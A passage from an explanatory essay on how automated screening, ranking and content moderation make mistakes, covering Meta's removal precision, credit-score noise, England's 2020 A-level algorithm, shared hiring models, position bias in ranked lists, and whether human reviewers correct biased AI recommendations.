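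By the end of March, Meta had halved its mistakes in the United States. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) puts the reduction at more than 75 per cent. A higher bar for removal should also leave more harmful posts up, and may have done so on Facebook. Between the last quarter of 2024 and the first of 2025, violent and graphic content rose from 0.06–0.07 per cent of what people viewed to about 0.09 per cent. Meta attributed this rise partly to its efforts to make fewer mistakes. Bullying and harassment rose by about 0.01 percentage points.

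Critics doubt the comparison between these seemingly small increases and the large reduction in mistakes. The trade publication Social Media Today pointed out that a company that removes less will make fewer mistakes. If Meta removed 1,000 posts, 150 of them by mistake, and then removed only 500 with the same accuracy, it would make 75 and could announce that it had halved its mistakes. SMEX, a digital rights organisation based in Beirut, objected that Meta had also changed how it assesses violations such as hate speech. A post that no longer breaks the rules is not counted in the figures for harmful content, however much harm it does.

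Meta later published its precision, the share of removals that were correct. Removing less content would not by itself raise this figure. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) reported precision above 90 per cent on Facebook and 87 per cent on Instagram. Its *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) gave figures of about 91 and 92 per cent by mid-2026. These results suggest a real improvement on the 80 to 90 per cent implied by the December 2024 estimate, although the figures may not cover the same removals. Meta also acknowledges that the people who check its samples sometimes make mistakes.

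Overall precision can hide much worse results for some rules. Meta's *False Positive Volume* (2025) explains that Facebook acts on hundreds of millions of posts a quarter for spam but fewer than ten million for violence and incitement, so the overall figure mostly reflects the largest categories. Some users may also suffer more mistakes than others. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) pointed to reports that Meta's errors had included heavy censorship of LGBTQ+ content.

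Meta's precision is close to the bookkeeping gate's 94 per cent, but the gate refuses one in five qualified applicants, while Meta wrongly removes fewer than one in a thousand posts, because nearly all posts are harmless. With hundreds of billions of posts a quarter, that could still mean a hundred million or more wrongful removals. Automatic removal can also go wrong suddenly. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) mentions a bug that briefly more than doubled wrongful removals in late 2025.

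Wrongly hiding a post does less harm than wrongly deleting one, but hiding may also achieve less. *Automated Content Moderation Increases Adherence to Community Guidelines* (Horta Ribeiro, Cheng and West, 2022) studied 412 million comments that American adults posted on Facebook between June and August 2022. A classifier scored each comment for violence and incitement. Facebook hid comments that scored above one cut-off from anyone who hadn't chosen to see all comments. It usually deleted comments above a higher cut-off and warned the people who wrote them. The researchers compared comments just below each cut-off with those just above it, since these should be almost the same apart from how Facebook treated them.

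In threads with 20 or fewer earlier comments, deleting one comment led to about 0.9 fewer later comments that Facebook hid or deleted, compared with an average of about 1.5 in threads just below the cut-off. Other people in the thread also broke the rules less. First-time offenders had 0.12 fewer comments hidden or deleted over the next week, compared with an average of 0.23 just below the cut-off, and this effect persisted after four weeks. They also posted less at first, but this had faded by the third week. Hiding a comment had no significant effect on any of these outcomes.

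So leaving a threatening comment up, even out of sight, can do more harm than that comment does by itself, because others may follow it. Some of the commenters who temporarily went silent had presumably done nothing wrong, and their silence is a harm of wrongful deletion. But the study measures the effect of hiding only for comments near the lower cut-off, which were less likely to break the rules. Deletion also came with a warning, and with a one-day suspension for repeat offenders. Hiding comments and warning the people who wrote them might bring much of the same benefit.

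### Refusing a loan or charging more

Lenders can charge risky borrowers more instead of refusing them. Suppose a lender makes one-year loans of $1,000 to people with a 5 per cent chance of repaying nothing. Ignoring its other costs, it breaks even if it charges each borrower about $53 in interest. If the risk is 20 per cent, it has to charge $250. A borrower whose true risk is 5 per cent but whose score implies 20 per cent overpays by nearly $200. If the lender used a gate that refused anyone scored above 10 per cent, she would get no loan. Overcharging her is usually the less harmful mistake, and repaying the loan gives her a record that can correct her score.

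Raising interest rates doesn't always compensate a lender for risk, because borrowers who struggle to pay the interest are more likely to default. The economists Joseph Stiglitz and Andrew Weiss showed in 1981 that higher rates can also drive away safe borrowers, so a lender may earn more by refusing some people than by charging them more.

Mistaken scores affect some groups more than others. Blattner and Nelson (2021), in *How Costly is Noise?*, linked the credit reports of 50 million Americans to property records and data on income and ethnicity. To check the scores of people who had been refused mortgages, they looked at whether those people repaid other debts, such as car loans. A widely used credit score predicted default 7 per cent less well for minority applicants and 9 per cent less well for low-income applicants. In their model of mortgage lending, the random error in the score was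 2.2 times as large for minority applicants as for others.

Random error sounds neutral, but it can exclude good borrowers. A sensible lender gives less weight to an unreliable score and more to the average for similar applicants. Suppose the average applicant has a 12 per cent risk of default, the lender refuses anyone above 8 per cent, and two applicants both have a true risk and a score of 4 per cent. If the first applicant's score is reliable, the lender might give it a weight of 0.8:

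0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × 12 = 5.6 per cent

If the error in the second applicant's score is 2.2 times as large, the weight falls to about 0.45:

0.45 × 4 + 0.55 × 12 = 8.4 per cent

The lender approves the first applicant and refuses the second, although they are equally safe and have the same score. If the average applicant were safe enough to approve, the noise would instead help bad risks get loans.

Better software wouldn't solve much of this. When Blattner and Nelson trained a separate model for each group, the difference in accuracy barely changed. About half of it came from the credit files, especially thin files, which record only a few loans or a few years of history. They estimate that making the scores equally precise would cut the gap in approval rates by about half. Their model leaves out interest rates, so it can't show how many refused borrowers would have been better off with an expensive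 loan. But refusal keeps borrowers from adding to a thin file, which makes another refusal more likely.

### England's A-level grades in 2020

In 2020 the pandemic forced the government to cancel A-levels, the exams that most applicants in England need for university. Teachers instead estimated each student's grade and ranked the students in each subject. Ofqual, the exam regulator, worried that teachers would be too generous, so it used an algorithm. For each school and subject, the algorithm took the grades from the previous three years, adjusted them for how well the new students had done in earlier exams, and assigned them in the order of the teachers' ranking. A brilliant student at a school that had rarely produced top grades therefore had little chance of getting one.

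For classes of about five or fewer, the algorithm used the teachers' grades, because past results are a poor guide to how such small groups will do. Private schools have more small classes, and the share of their grades that were A or A* rose by 4.7 percentage points from the year before, compared with 2 points at state comprehensives.

Students received their results on 13 August, and about 39 per cent of the grades were lower than the teachers' estimates. The algorithm only assigned grades, but most university offers required particular grades and so in effect set a cut-off. A student given a lower grade could therefore lose her place. Universities could still accept someone who had narrowly missed the required grades, and some did.

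After four days of protests, the government let students keep the higher of the teacher's grade and the algorithm's. The share of A and A* grades rose to about 38 per cent, from about 28 per cent under the algorithm and 25 per cent in 2019. UCAS, which handles university applications, estimated that about 15,000 students rejected by their first-choice university now met its conditions.

The reversal undid wrongful exclusions by allowing many more wrongful admissions. Ofqual was probably right that teachers' grades were too high overall, but it couldn't tell which students deserved lower ones, and students who were wrongly downgraded could lose the course they had planned on. The government could be generous because most universities had room for extra students. It lifted its limits on student numbers, but universities still asked some people to wait a year for full courses, and these deferrals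 left fewer places for the next year's applicants. An employer with one vacancy can't make up for a wrongful rejection by taking on an extra person.

### When every employer refuses the same person

A student with a wrong grade had the same wrong grade at every university, and job applicants can face the same problem when employers share a model. Suppose 200 qualified bookkeepers each apply to ten employers, and each employer's gate wrongly refuses 20 per cent of them, for a total of 400 wrongful refusals. If the mistakes are independent, each bookkeeper gets two wrongful refusals on average, and almost certainly nobody gets ten. If all the employers use the same model and cut-off, 40 bookkeepers get ten each and the other 160 get none.

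A wrongful exclusion does more harm the more often the same person has already suffered one, so the same number of errors does more harm when they fall on fewer people. Two refusals are an annoyance, while ten may mean months without work, lost savings and a decision to stop looking. An employer that looks only at its own applicants can't see this accumulated harm.

Creel and Hellman (2021) make the moral version of this argument in *The Algorithmic Leviathan*. They think an arbitrary decision by one employer is not usually a moral problem, but becomes one when many organisations use the same algorithm, or different algorithms built on the same data, and so keep excluding the same person for no good reason. *Picking on the Same Person* (2022) turned this worry into a testable hypothesis that the more components systems share, the more often people will get the same result from all of them.

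*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 4.2 million real applications to 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. All the employers used pymetrics, a company that scores applicants on how they play a set of online games. Its models recommended against about 42 per cent of applications, and employers typically rejected those applicants without a human reviewing them.

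Of the people who applied for four positions, the models recommended rejecting 10 per cent for all four. Of those who applied for ten, they recommended rejecting 4 per cent for all ten. If each application had an independent 42 per cent chance of rejection, these figures would be about 3 per cent and less than 0.02 per cent. This comparison is rough, because people who apply ten times may be weaker candidates than average. But Bommasani and colleagues still found more repeated rejection than expected by chance after accounting for each position's rejection rate. An earlier experiment, in which researchers sent 83,000 fictional applications to 108 large American companies, found no more repeated rejection than expected by chance.

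One reason for the difference is that pymetrics reused an applicant's game results for 330 days, so one poor performance could hurt her applications for most of a year. Applying more widely helped. The researchers ran 939 applicants through 495 of the company's models, and 52 models recommended even the least successful applicant. But applicants would have to try about 25 plausible positions to have a 99.9 per cent chance of at least one recommendation, compared with 10 if the models' decisions were independent. Because of the selective labels problem, the study can't show how many of the repeated rejections were mistakes.

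Ratings from large language models may agree even more. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) had 20 models rate CVs, then simulated firms that each interviewed the top quarter of applicants. When 20 firms chose models at random, about 20 per cent of applicants got no interviews, compared with about 0.3 per cent if each firm had picked its interviewees independently. Buying from different vendors may not help much, since the more accurate models also tended to make more similar mistakes.

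Different models may reject the same applicant for a good reason. Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026), in *Monocultural Biases*, compared ten models before and after post-training, the stage at which developers teach a raw text predictor to follow instructions. Each model repeatedly chose which of two applicants to interview. After post-training, the share of applicants whom at least nine of the ten models usually turned down rose from 5.6 to 17.3 per cent. Most of the increase seems to have come from the models getting better at matching skills and experience to the job, which is what an employer wants. But age also made a difference, with the share at 20.1 per cent for applicants whose graduation date implied they were over 45 and 14.5 per cent for those under 35. The study used invented applicants and fairly small models, so its results show a risk but don't measure what employers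 are doing.

### Sharing a ranking instead of a cut-off

*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026) argues that critics have exaggerated the danger of firms sharing an algorithm. Suppose two firms with one vacancy each share a ranking that puts Ana first, Ben second and Cal third. The first firm hires Ana. The second firm can't, so it hires Ben, even though the first firm turned him down. If the firms shared a gate that only Ana could pass, both would refuse Ben and one job would stay empty.

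With a fixed number of jobs and applicants, the same number of people end up without work whether employers share a ranking or use different ones. The difference between a shared ranking and a shared gate therefore depends on how many jobs there are. Suppose all 1,000 bookkeeping applicants apply to employers who hire strictly from the top of the same list, and a gate would exclude everyone below 360th place. With 150 jobs, the gate changes nothing because employers never get that far down the list. With 500 jobs, the bookkeeper eventually gets hired under the ranking, but the gate excludes her and leaves 140 jobs unfilled until employers lower it.

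A shared ranking repeats the error just as reliably, because a wrong score of 62 puts the bookkeeper in 410th place on every list. But it keeps excluding her only while enough people above her are still looking for work, which could be months, or years in a weak job market. Different models might have put her near the top of at least one list. Hedden and Raghavan agree that several independent models can pick better people than one model of the same quality, though they think one combined model could do as well if it were practical to build. They give little weight to human attention that doesn't change who gets the job, and anyone who thinks applicants are owed a hearing will disagree.

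This argument is weaker outside hiring. A bank can lend to everyone it thinks will repay, so approving one borrower doesn't move the next one up a queue. If every bank uses the same score and cut-off, a person with a wrong score may get no loan from any of them, however many other borrowers the banks have approved.

Sharing a model can even benefit applicants on average. *Monoculture in Matching Markets* (2023) predicted that when places are limited, a common algorithm selects worse applicants but leaves applicants better off overall. Kim and colleagues found much the same when they simulated 60 applicants competing for 30 jobs. With one shared model, the top applicants got offers from many firms and could choose their favorite. The average benefit in the simulation covers only the 30 who found work. A shared model also reduced the advantage of applying widely, which helps people who can't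 spend weeks applying. Sending 30 applications instead of one made a person about twice as likely to get a job, compared with seven times as likely when firms chose at random. Employers who want to keep one model but spread its mistakes across more people could use the partial lotteries that Jain and colleagues propose.

### People who never apply

All these counts start with the people who applied, but a gate can change who they are. In *The Gatekeeper Effect*, Koren (2023) uses a theoretical model to show that adding a gate can attract weaker applicants. Suppose a job is worth 100 to someone who suits it, and the final test costs her 40 in preparation and travel. She thinks she has a 30 per cent chance of being suitable, and only suitable people pass. Without a gate, applying is worth 0.3 × 100 − 40, or −10, so she stays at home. Now add a gate that lets through 80 per cent of suitable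 people and 20 per cent of the rest. She has a 24 per cent chance of getting the job and only a 38 per cent chance of having to take the test:

0.24 × 100 − 0.38 × 40 = 8.8

She applies because, if she has no chance of passing the test, the gate will probably reject her before she has to take it. Other doubtful candidates do the same, so the average quality of applications falls.

The gate has the opposite effect on people for whom it is less accurate. In Koren's model, when two candidates compete for one job, the candidate for whom the gate is less accurate is more hesitant to apply. If people like her stay away, the employer collects less data about them, and the gate may become even less accurate for them without anyone having rejected them.

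A soft ranking may still deter some people from applying. In an online experiment reported in *Human–AI Evaluation and Gender Transparency* (Irlenbusch, Rau and Rilke, 2026), people wrote job applications and then decided whether to enter them in a contest judged by humans, ChatGPT or both. When ChatGPT judged alone, the share of women who applied was 4.6 percentage points lower than with human judges, and the share of men was 3.2 points lower. Application rates also fell when humans and ChatGPT judged together. Women who had avoided competition in an earlier task applied least often, although ChatGPT rated their applications highest of any group.

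The evidence on women is mixed, however. Irlenbusch and colleagues cite a field study of hiring in the technology industry. The share of women among the top applicants more than doubled when candidates were told that AI would assess them, apparently because women expected it to be less prejudiced than a recruiter. The effect probably depends on what people believe about the software and the humans it replaces.

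If ten qualified bookkeepers don't apply because they see that software will screen them, the employer's process loses 50 good candidates instead of 40. A recruiter who reads all 640 rejected applications won't find those ten.

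## How much a low position reduces a person's chances

People near the bottom of a ranking are less likely to be chosen, partly because they tend to be weaker and partly because of position bias, the tendency to choose items near the top of a list more often than their quality explains. Suppose the bookkeeping recruiter interviews 12 of the first hundred applicants on her list and three of the second hundred. In the earlier example, 60 of the first hundred are qualified and 50 of the second, so if she judged everyone on merit, she would interview about ten of the second hundred. Position bias accounts for the difference of seven.

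A real employer can't do this calculation because it doesn't know how many qualified people are in each hundred. Researchers isolate position bias by putting the list in random order or showing the same item in different places.

### Hotels in random order

The travel website Expedia did this with real customers between November 2012 and June 2013, showing some people the hotels matching their search in its usual order and others the hotels in random order. Ursu (2016), in *The Power of Rankings*, analysed 166,036 of these searches, about a third of them in random order. In the random lists, the average hotel got a click in about 4 per cent of the searches that displayed it. The table compares higher places with 21st place or lower, after allowing for differences such as price and star rating.

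| Place in the random list | Extra chance of a click |
|---|---|
| 1st–5th | 6.2 percentage points |
| 6th–10th | 2.7 points |
| 11th–15th | 1.4 points |
| 16th–20th | 0.8 points |

A hotel that drops from the top five to the next five loses 3.5 points, which is more than it can lose by falling any further from there.

When hotels were listed in random order, position made no measurable difference to whether people booked a hotel they had clicked on. In Expedia's usual order, bookings per click did fall further down the list, because Expedia had put the more suitable hotels first. A researcher with only those lists might have attributed the fall in both clicks and bookings per click to position. Ursu estimated that moving a hotel down one place was equivalent to raising its price by $2.64 on average, while earlier studies without random orders had estimated as much as $35.

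Customers might have clicked near the top because they assumed the best hotels were there, or because looking further takes effort. Ursu could test this because Expedia often reserved certain places, such as the fifth, to advertise an unnamed hotel at a discount. The advertisement pushed the next hotel down a place without changing which hotels ranked above it. People clicked less on the hotels it pushed down, which suggests that the effort of looking further mattered.

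The Expedia data include only searches with at least one click, and Expedia oversampled those that ended in a booking. No list had more than 38 hotels. Recruiters are paid to search, and they tend to look further down a list than ordinary web users.

### Choosing candidates from a list

*Does fair ranking lead to fair recruitment outcomes?* (December 2025) reports the closest experiment to the bookkeeper's situation. Fabris, Rus and colleagues recruited 142 people in Europe through a crowdsourcing site and had them shortlist candidates for ten jobs, such as warehouse specialist and frontend developer. Each participant saw lists of either 10 or 20 invented candidates and had to pick either one or three. The experiment produced more than 10,000 shortlisting outcomes.

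Other crowdworkers had rated how well each candidate fitted the job, without seeing names, employers or colleges. The researchers used these ratings in three ranking rules. One sorted everyone by rating. The other two sorted European and non-European candidates separately and then merged the lists. The discriminatory rule took the next person from the European list with a probability of 80 per cent, and the positive action rule did so with a probability of 20 per cent.

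The table gives the share of choices that came from the bottom half of the list.

| Condition | Bottom-half share | Alternative | Bottom-half share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidates' suitability varied widely | 18% | It varied little | 31% |
| Details hidden behind a click | 22% | Full profiles shown | 27% |
| 20 candidates | 23% | 10 candidates | 26% |
| One person to choose | 23% | Three to choose | 26% |
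| Participants told that AI had picked the list | 24% | Told nothing | 25% |

Comparing these figures with 50 per cent makes sense only if quality is unrelated to rank. For the jobs where suitability varied widely, the researchers had created eight strong candidates, eight weak ones and four in between. If the list ran from best to worst, a perfect recruiter would choose nobody from the bottom half. We therefore can't tell from the 18 per cent figure how much a low position hurt anyone's chances.

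For the other jobs, the researchers had designed all 20 candidates to be equally suitable, so without position bias about 50 per cent of the people chosen should have come from the bottom half. The actual share was 31 per cent, or 45 people from the bottom half for every 100 from the top half. This is decent evidence of position bias, though the ratings varied a little and may have reflected real differences. Fabris and colleagues treat the gap between 18 and 31 per cent as a change in position bias, but much of it could be due to participants recognising stronger candidates.

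Showing full profiles raised the bottom-half share by five percentage points, even though participants had to scroll further. This result is easier to interpret, because the candidates stayed the same. An employer could easily make the same change to its software. The effects of list length and shortlist size were small and statistically uncertain, and telling people about the AI made no clear difference.

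A high position also seems to have helped non-European candidates less than a low position hurt them. When the discriminatory rule put Europeans first, non-Europeans were about 22 per cent less likely than Europeans to make the shortlist. When positive action put non-Europeans first, the gap almost disappeared but didn't reverse. The contrast was sharper in the half of the experiments where participants chose most heavily from the top. In those, non-Europeans were 41 per cent less likely than Europeans to make the shortlist under the discriminatory rule, and only as likely as Europeans under positive action.

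Most of these participants were not recruiters, so Fabris and colleagues also interviewed 12 people with recruiting experience. Most of the interviewees worked down the list from the top. Four said that neither rank nor demographic information would affect their choice, and one of the four said he would have to look at every profile.

People may not notice that rank influences their choices. In *The Ranking Effect* (Chan, Saha and colleagues, 2025), 585 American Reddit users each looked at lists of ten posts and picked up to three they wanted to read. The researchers rotated the posts, so that different people saw the same post in different places but with mostly the same neighbours. Moving a post from the top to somewhere between sixth and tenth place cut its odds of selection by about 40 per cent. A post with a 30 per cent chance at the top would have about a 20 per cent chance lower down.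 Participants rarely gave position as a reason for their choices, and they didn't rate the lower posts as less relevant, less trustworthy or worse made.

### Moving women up the list

Reordering a list can also show how much a group loses from being ranked low. Sühr, Hilgard and Lakkaraju (2020), in *Does Fair Ranking Improve Minority Outcomes?*, took three lists of workers from TaskRabbit, a site where people hire help with odd jobs. Each list had seven men and three women, with most of the women in the bottom half. The researchers asked 1,079 people to choose four workers from each list, in order of preference. Some saw TaskRabbit's order, some a random order, and some a "fair" order that moved women up to match their share of workers on the site.

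| Job | Women's share of first choices: TaskRabbit order | Random order | Fair order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving house | 10.3% | 22.0% | 27.7% |
| Event staffing | 15.6% | 22.3% | 28.7% |
| Shopping | 20.7% | 24.5% | 27.8% |

Shuffling the list doubled women's share of first choices for moving jobs. Across all four choices, the fair order raised women's share by only about five percentage points for moving jobs and less for the other two kinds of job. Position mattered most in deciding who came first, so a low position is especially harmful to someone competing for a single vacancy.

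A higher position didn't help everyone equally. In one list, where the women had completed far fewer jobs than the men, the fair order raised the women's share of first choices for moving jobs from about 5 to 12 per cent. In another, where the women's records compared well with the men's, their share rose from about 25 to 61 per cent. The researchers also swapped the genders, so that men had the women's records and low positions. Those men received 17.3 per cent of first choices for moving jobs, compared with 10.3 per cent for the women, so low positions did not fully explain the women's smaller share.

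All ten workers fitted on one page, so the effect can't be due to participants failing to scroll. But Sühr and colleagues told participants that the ranking drew on full CVs, which the participants couldn't see, so following the ranking was partly a sensible use of evidence. Some participants instead picked from the bottom to give inexperienced workers a chance.

### Recommended applicants

Ursu found that position affects whether people look at an option but has little effect after that, and there is a close parallel in hiring. In *Search and Signaling on an Online Labor Market*, Lu (2018), with Moshe Barach and Ming Leung, studied 1.5 million applications to a freelancing site whose software recommended some applicants to employers. They compared applicants who narrowly earned a recommendation with those who narrowly missed one, since these groups should be almost equally good.

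A recommendation raised the chance of being hired by about 50 per cent. For example, if two in every 100 applicants just below the cutoff were hired, three in every 100 just above it would be. About 70 per cent of the increase came from employers being more likely to open the application. Among applicants who reached an interview, the recommendation made no difference. Its effect was larger for low-value jobs, where employers presumably had less reason to search carefully.

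A recommendation is an annotation, so these applicants gained an advantage even though the software may not have reordered anyone. A "recommended" badge on another applicant's file could affect the bookkeeper's chances as much as her own place on the list.

Whether one person's advantage takes a job from another depends on what the employer would otherwise have done. *The effects of algorithmic labor market recommendations* (Horton, 2017) describes a freelancing site that suggested workers whom employers could invite to apply. Employers with technical vacancies filled 20 per cent more of them when they received suggestions, and there was no evidence that other candidates lost out. The suggestions worked best for vacancies likely to attract few applicants, where the employer might otherwise have hired nobody.

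Lu found displacement in a different experiment, which gave employers filters to search for freelancers. Employers with the filters contacted 12 per cent more workers but made no more hires overall. They hired more of the people they invited and fewer of those who had applied unprompted. The bookkeeper's employer has one vacancy and 1,000 applicants, so any boost it gives one applicant almost certainly reduces another's chances.

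### A score that decides how much to read

A score can also determine how long a reviewer spends on a file. From 2013, the computer science department at the University of Texas at Austin used a system called GRADE for its PhD admissions. Austin Waters and Risto Miikkulainen built it and trained it on the department's past admissions decisions to predict how likely the committee was to admit each new applicant. Reviewers spent most of their time on applicants near the borderline. Someone still looked at every application, but those with very low or very high scores usually got a quick check instead of several full readings.

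Waters and Miikkulainen estimated that this cut total reviewing time by at least 74 per cent. It probably did no harm in most clear cases. But GRADE would tend to give low scores to applicants whose strengths previous committees had undervalued, and they would then be less likely to get the full reading that might have revealed those strengths. A reviewer's agreement with a low score after a brief look would be only weak evidence that the score was right. Full readings of a few randomly chosen, unmarked low scorers, as in the bookkeeping example, would have been a better test.

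The department stopped using GRADE in 2020. Critics had objected that a model trained on past decisions would repeat past prejudices, but the university said it dropped the system because changes in the data and software had made it hard to maintain. The decision to drop GRADE therefore doesn't show that it kept good applicants out.

### How much audience a demoted post loses

Measuring a demotion on social media is harder, because every feed puts some posts below others. Leerssen (2023) proposes calling it a demotion when a platform calculates a post's relevance score from expected engagement and then adjusts it. This lets researchers compare the audience the post got with the audience its original score would have brought.

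The same adjustment can demote a post for one user and, in practice, remove it from another's feed. Suppose a platform halves a post's score, and users typically scroll as far as posts scoring 50. A devoted follower still sees the post when its score falls from 120 to 60, but a casual reader, for whom it falls from 80 to 40, doesn't reach it.

Outsiders rarely have the data for this comparison, so the best-known figures come from the platforms. Facebook estimated that demotion cut views of posts rated false by 80 per cent on average. YouTube announced in 2019 that changes to its recommendations had cut by 70 per cent the time Americans spent watching borderline videos recommended from channels they didn't subscribe to. That figure leaves out views from subscriptions and searches, so the total audience probably fell by less.

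Stronger measures can have an even larger effect. Before the 2020 US election, Facebook introduced emergency measures that included a "virality circuit breaker" to slow the spread of posts. According to Tech Policy Press' *the need to make content moderation transparent*, views of misinformation labelled by fact-checkers fell from more than 50 million in July to almost none in the days before the vote. The fall can't be attributed to demotion alone, because Facebook introduced several measures and there was no unaffected version of the site for comparison. If demotion did cause most of it, it hid those posts about as effectively as deleting them would have.

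The EU now collects platforms' moderation decisions in a public database under the Digital Services Act. PYMNTS's *Beyond Removal* (2025) uses it to examine how platforms reduce visibility, and divides the practice into four main types. Such records can show how often a platform says it demotes posts, but not how many views each post lost, so a mild demotion can look the same as one that leaves a post with almost no readers.

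### Job adverts that people never see

A person can also lose an opportunity before any list of applicants exists. An employer advertising on Facebook chooses a target audience and a budget. The budget rarely covers everyone in that audience, so Facebook's software picks who sees the advert, based partly on predictions of who will respond and on what other advertisers are bidding for the same people. Nobody has rejected the people who miss out, but most of them will never know the job existed.

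Muhammad Ali, Piotr Sapiezynski and colleagues tested this in *Discrimination through optimization* (2019) by buying adverts for different jobs with the same target audience. Adverts for supermarket cashiers reached an audience that was 85 per cent women, while adverts for lumber industry jobs reached one that was 90 per cent men. If the target audience had equal numbers of men and women, a woman would have been nearly six times as likely as a man to see the cashier advert. The researchers also found racial differences in who saw housing adverts.

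Advertising prices, as well as predictions about who will respond, can affect who sees an advert. Anja Lambrecht and Catherine Tucker (2019), in *Algorithmic Bias?*, ran an advert for careers in science and technology in 191 countries. It reached over 20 per cent more men than women, although women who saw it were no less likely to click. Other advertisers were willing to pay more to reach young women, so a system buying cheap views showed the advert to more men.

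Basileal Imana, Aleksandra Korolova and John Heidemann (2021) tested whether platforms show job adverts unequally to men and women only because the software finds people who are suited to the job. They advertised pairs of jobs with similar requirements at companies with different workforces, such as delivery driving for Domino's, whose drivers are mostly men, and for Instacart, where more women work. Facebook showed the Domino's advert to a higher proportion of men than it did the Instacart advert. The researchers found no such skew on LinkedIn, so it isn't an unavoidable result of targeted advertising. In 2024 they found that Meta delivered adverts for some for-profit colleges to a higher proportion of Black users than comparable adverts for public ones. Here, seeing the advert may be what harms people, since some of those colleges had a record of poor results for students.

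In 2022 Meta settled a case with the US Department of Justice over housing adverts. It agreed to build a system that narrows the gap between the people an advertiser is trying to reach and the people who see the advert. An advertiser can't easily close that gap, because it doesn't control the delivery software.

### When position acts as a gate

An applicant's chance of an interview can be split into two parts:

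chance of interview = chance the recruiter opens her file × chance she is chosen once it is open

Suppose the recruiter interviews one in five applicants like the bookkeeper once she has opened their files. If she opens half the files around 410th place, the bookkeeper's chance of an interview is 10 per cent. If she opens one in a hundred, it is 0.2 per cent, and an excellent covering letter will hardly change that. The hotel and freelancing studies suggest that position and recommendations mainly affect who gets looked at. Sühr and colleagues' participants could see everyone and still favoured those at the top, so position can also affect who gets chosen after being seen, at least when people believe the ranking reflects information they don't have.

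A low place on a short list that the reviewer can see in full reduces a person's chances but doesn't remove them. Even when candidates were equally suitable, Fabris and colleagues' participants made nearly a third of their choices from the bottom half. Position starts to act as a gate when opening the next file takes an extra step that most people don't take. Ursu found that customers on a similar travel site looked only at the first page of results in 67 per cent of searches, so in most searches they never saw the top hotel on the second page, however good it was. Advert delivery is even closer to a gate, because a person who isn't shown the advert can't apply unless they find the job some other way.

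None of the experiments on choosing workers used a list of more than 20 people, so they don't show how often a recruiter would reach 410th place. A low position may also hurt a candidate whom the recruiter does reach. *The Initial Screening Order Problem* (2023) models a recruiter who tires as she reads, so her errors depend on a candidate's place in the order. In this model, she can meet a quota for each group and still treat two equally good candidates differently because she read one application when fresh and the other when tired.

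## Whether human reviewers correct the AI's mistakes

Opening the bookkeeper's file helps her only if the recruiter is willing to disagree with the score of 62 and is right to do so. Researchers usually study these two conditions separately. Some study whether reviewers notice wrong outputs, while others study whether decisions get better or worse when reviewers override the AI, meaning that they make a decision that differs from its output.

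A reviewer can do well on one and badly on the other. Suppose software advises three recruiters on the same 100 applicants and is wrong about 20 of them.

| Recruiter | Overrides of wrong advice | Overrides of right advice | Mistakes at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always agrees | 0 of 20 | 0 of 80 | 20 |
| Disagrees often | 10 of 20 | 20 of 80 | 30 |
| Disagrees seldom | 8 of 20 | 2 of 80 | 14 |

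The recruiter who disagrees often is twice as likely to reject wrong advice as right advice, so she does notice mistakes. She still ends up with ten more mistakes than if she had accepted all the software's advice. If all mistakes are equally harmful and the software is right 80 per cent of the time, her overrides help only if she is more than four times as likely to reject wrong advice as right advice. If it is right 95 per cent of the time, she has to be more than 19 times as likely. A recruiter whose overrides used to help could therefore do harm once the software becomes more accurate.

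### Following a biased recommendation

The most discouraging evidence on whether reviewers notice an AI's mistakes comes from an experiment with biased hiring software. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) paid 528 people in the United States to choose interviewees for 16 kinds of job. Each list had two White men, two Black, Asian or Hispanic men, and a fifth man who was clearly unqualified. The first four had equally good CVs, and their names and student or heritage groups signalled their race. Participants had four minutes to choose three people, so anyone who skipped the unqualified man had to pick two men from one group and one from the other.

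The researchers wrote the AI's recommendations themselves. In the moderate version, the AI preferred either White candidates or the others, about as often as three real language models had preferred White candidates in a screening test. In the severe version, it recommended both candidates from one group and neither from the other. The table gives the results for well-paid jobs, such as sales engineer and nurse practitioner.

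| AI's recommendations | How often the AI favoured White candidates | How often participants did |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% |
| Neutral | 50% | 49% |
| Moderate bias towards White candidates | 74% | 75% |
| Moderate bias against them | 26% | 25% |
| White candidates only | 100% | 90% |
| Minority candidates only | 0% | 9% |

When the AI was moderately biased, participants reproduced its preference almost exactly. At least one minority candidate always got through, because there were three places for four good candidates, two of them White, so the 90 per cent figure does not mean that minority candidates had hardly any chance. Without AI, each good candidate had about a 75 per cent chance of an interview. When the AI recommended only White candidates, a White candidate's chance rose to about 95 per cent and a minority candidate's fell to about 55 per cent.

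Little reduced the AI's influence. Participants resisted severe bias about one time in ten, and slightly more often for low-paid jobs. Some participants first took an implicit association test, a timed sorting task that measures how closely a person links race with status. This seemed to shift choices by about 13 per cent towards candidates who didn't fit the stereotype for the job, but none of the individual comparisons was statistically significant. Hiring experience made no clear difference, though participants typically had little. Even people who rated the recommendations as poor tended to follow them. When the AI recommended only minority candidates for well-paid jobs, these people were still 45 per cent less likely to favour White candidates than without AI.

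However, the experiment made it easy to defer to the AI. Participants had no information about the candidates that the AI lacked, and the four good candidates were equally suitable, so following the recommendation was a reasonable way to break a tie. Each participant also saw at most one severely biased list. An AI that picked two of the four at random would choose both White men in one list out of six on average, so a single list is very weak evidence of bias, although an auditor with a hundred lists would spot the pattern at once.

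Discrimination is therefore hard to notice for someone reviewing one case at a time. Wilson and colleagues give good reason to doubt that a human reviewer will stop it. Their results provide less evidence about whether recruiters would miss a mistake about a particular person when they had the means to check it.

### Reviewers with somewhere else to look

Child-welfare hotline staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, did have the means to check. They take calls about possible abuse or neglect and decide which ones to investigate. Starting in August 2016, software showed them a risk score from 1 to 20, based on public records about the family. If the predicted risk of a child being taken into care was high enough, the screen labelled the investigation mandatory, but staff could decline it with a supervisor's approval.

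Some of the software's database queries wrongly returned zeros, so for some calls the staff saw a score that was too high or too low. This created an experiment that nobody could ethically have set up on purpose. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) recalculated the scores and compared them with what the staff had seen and done.

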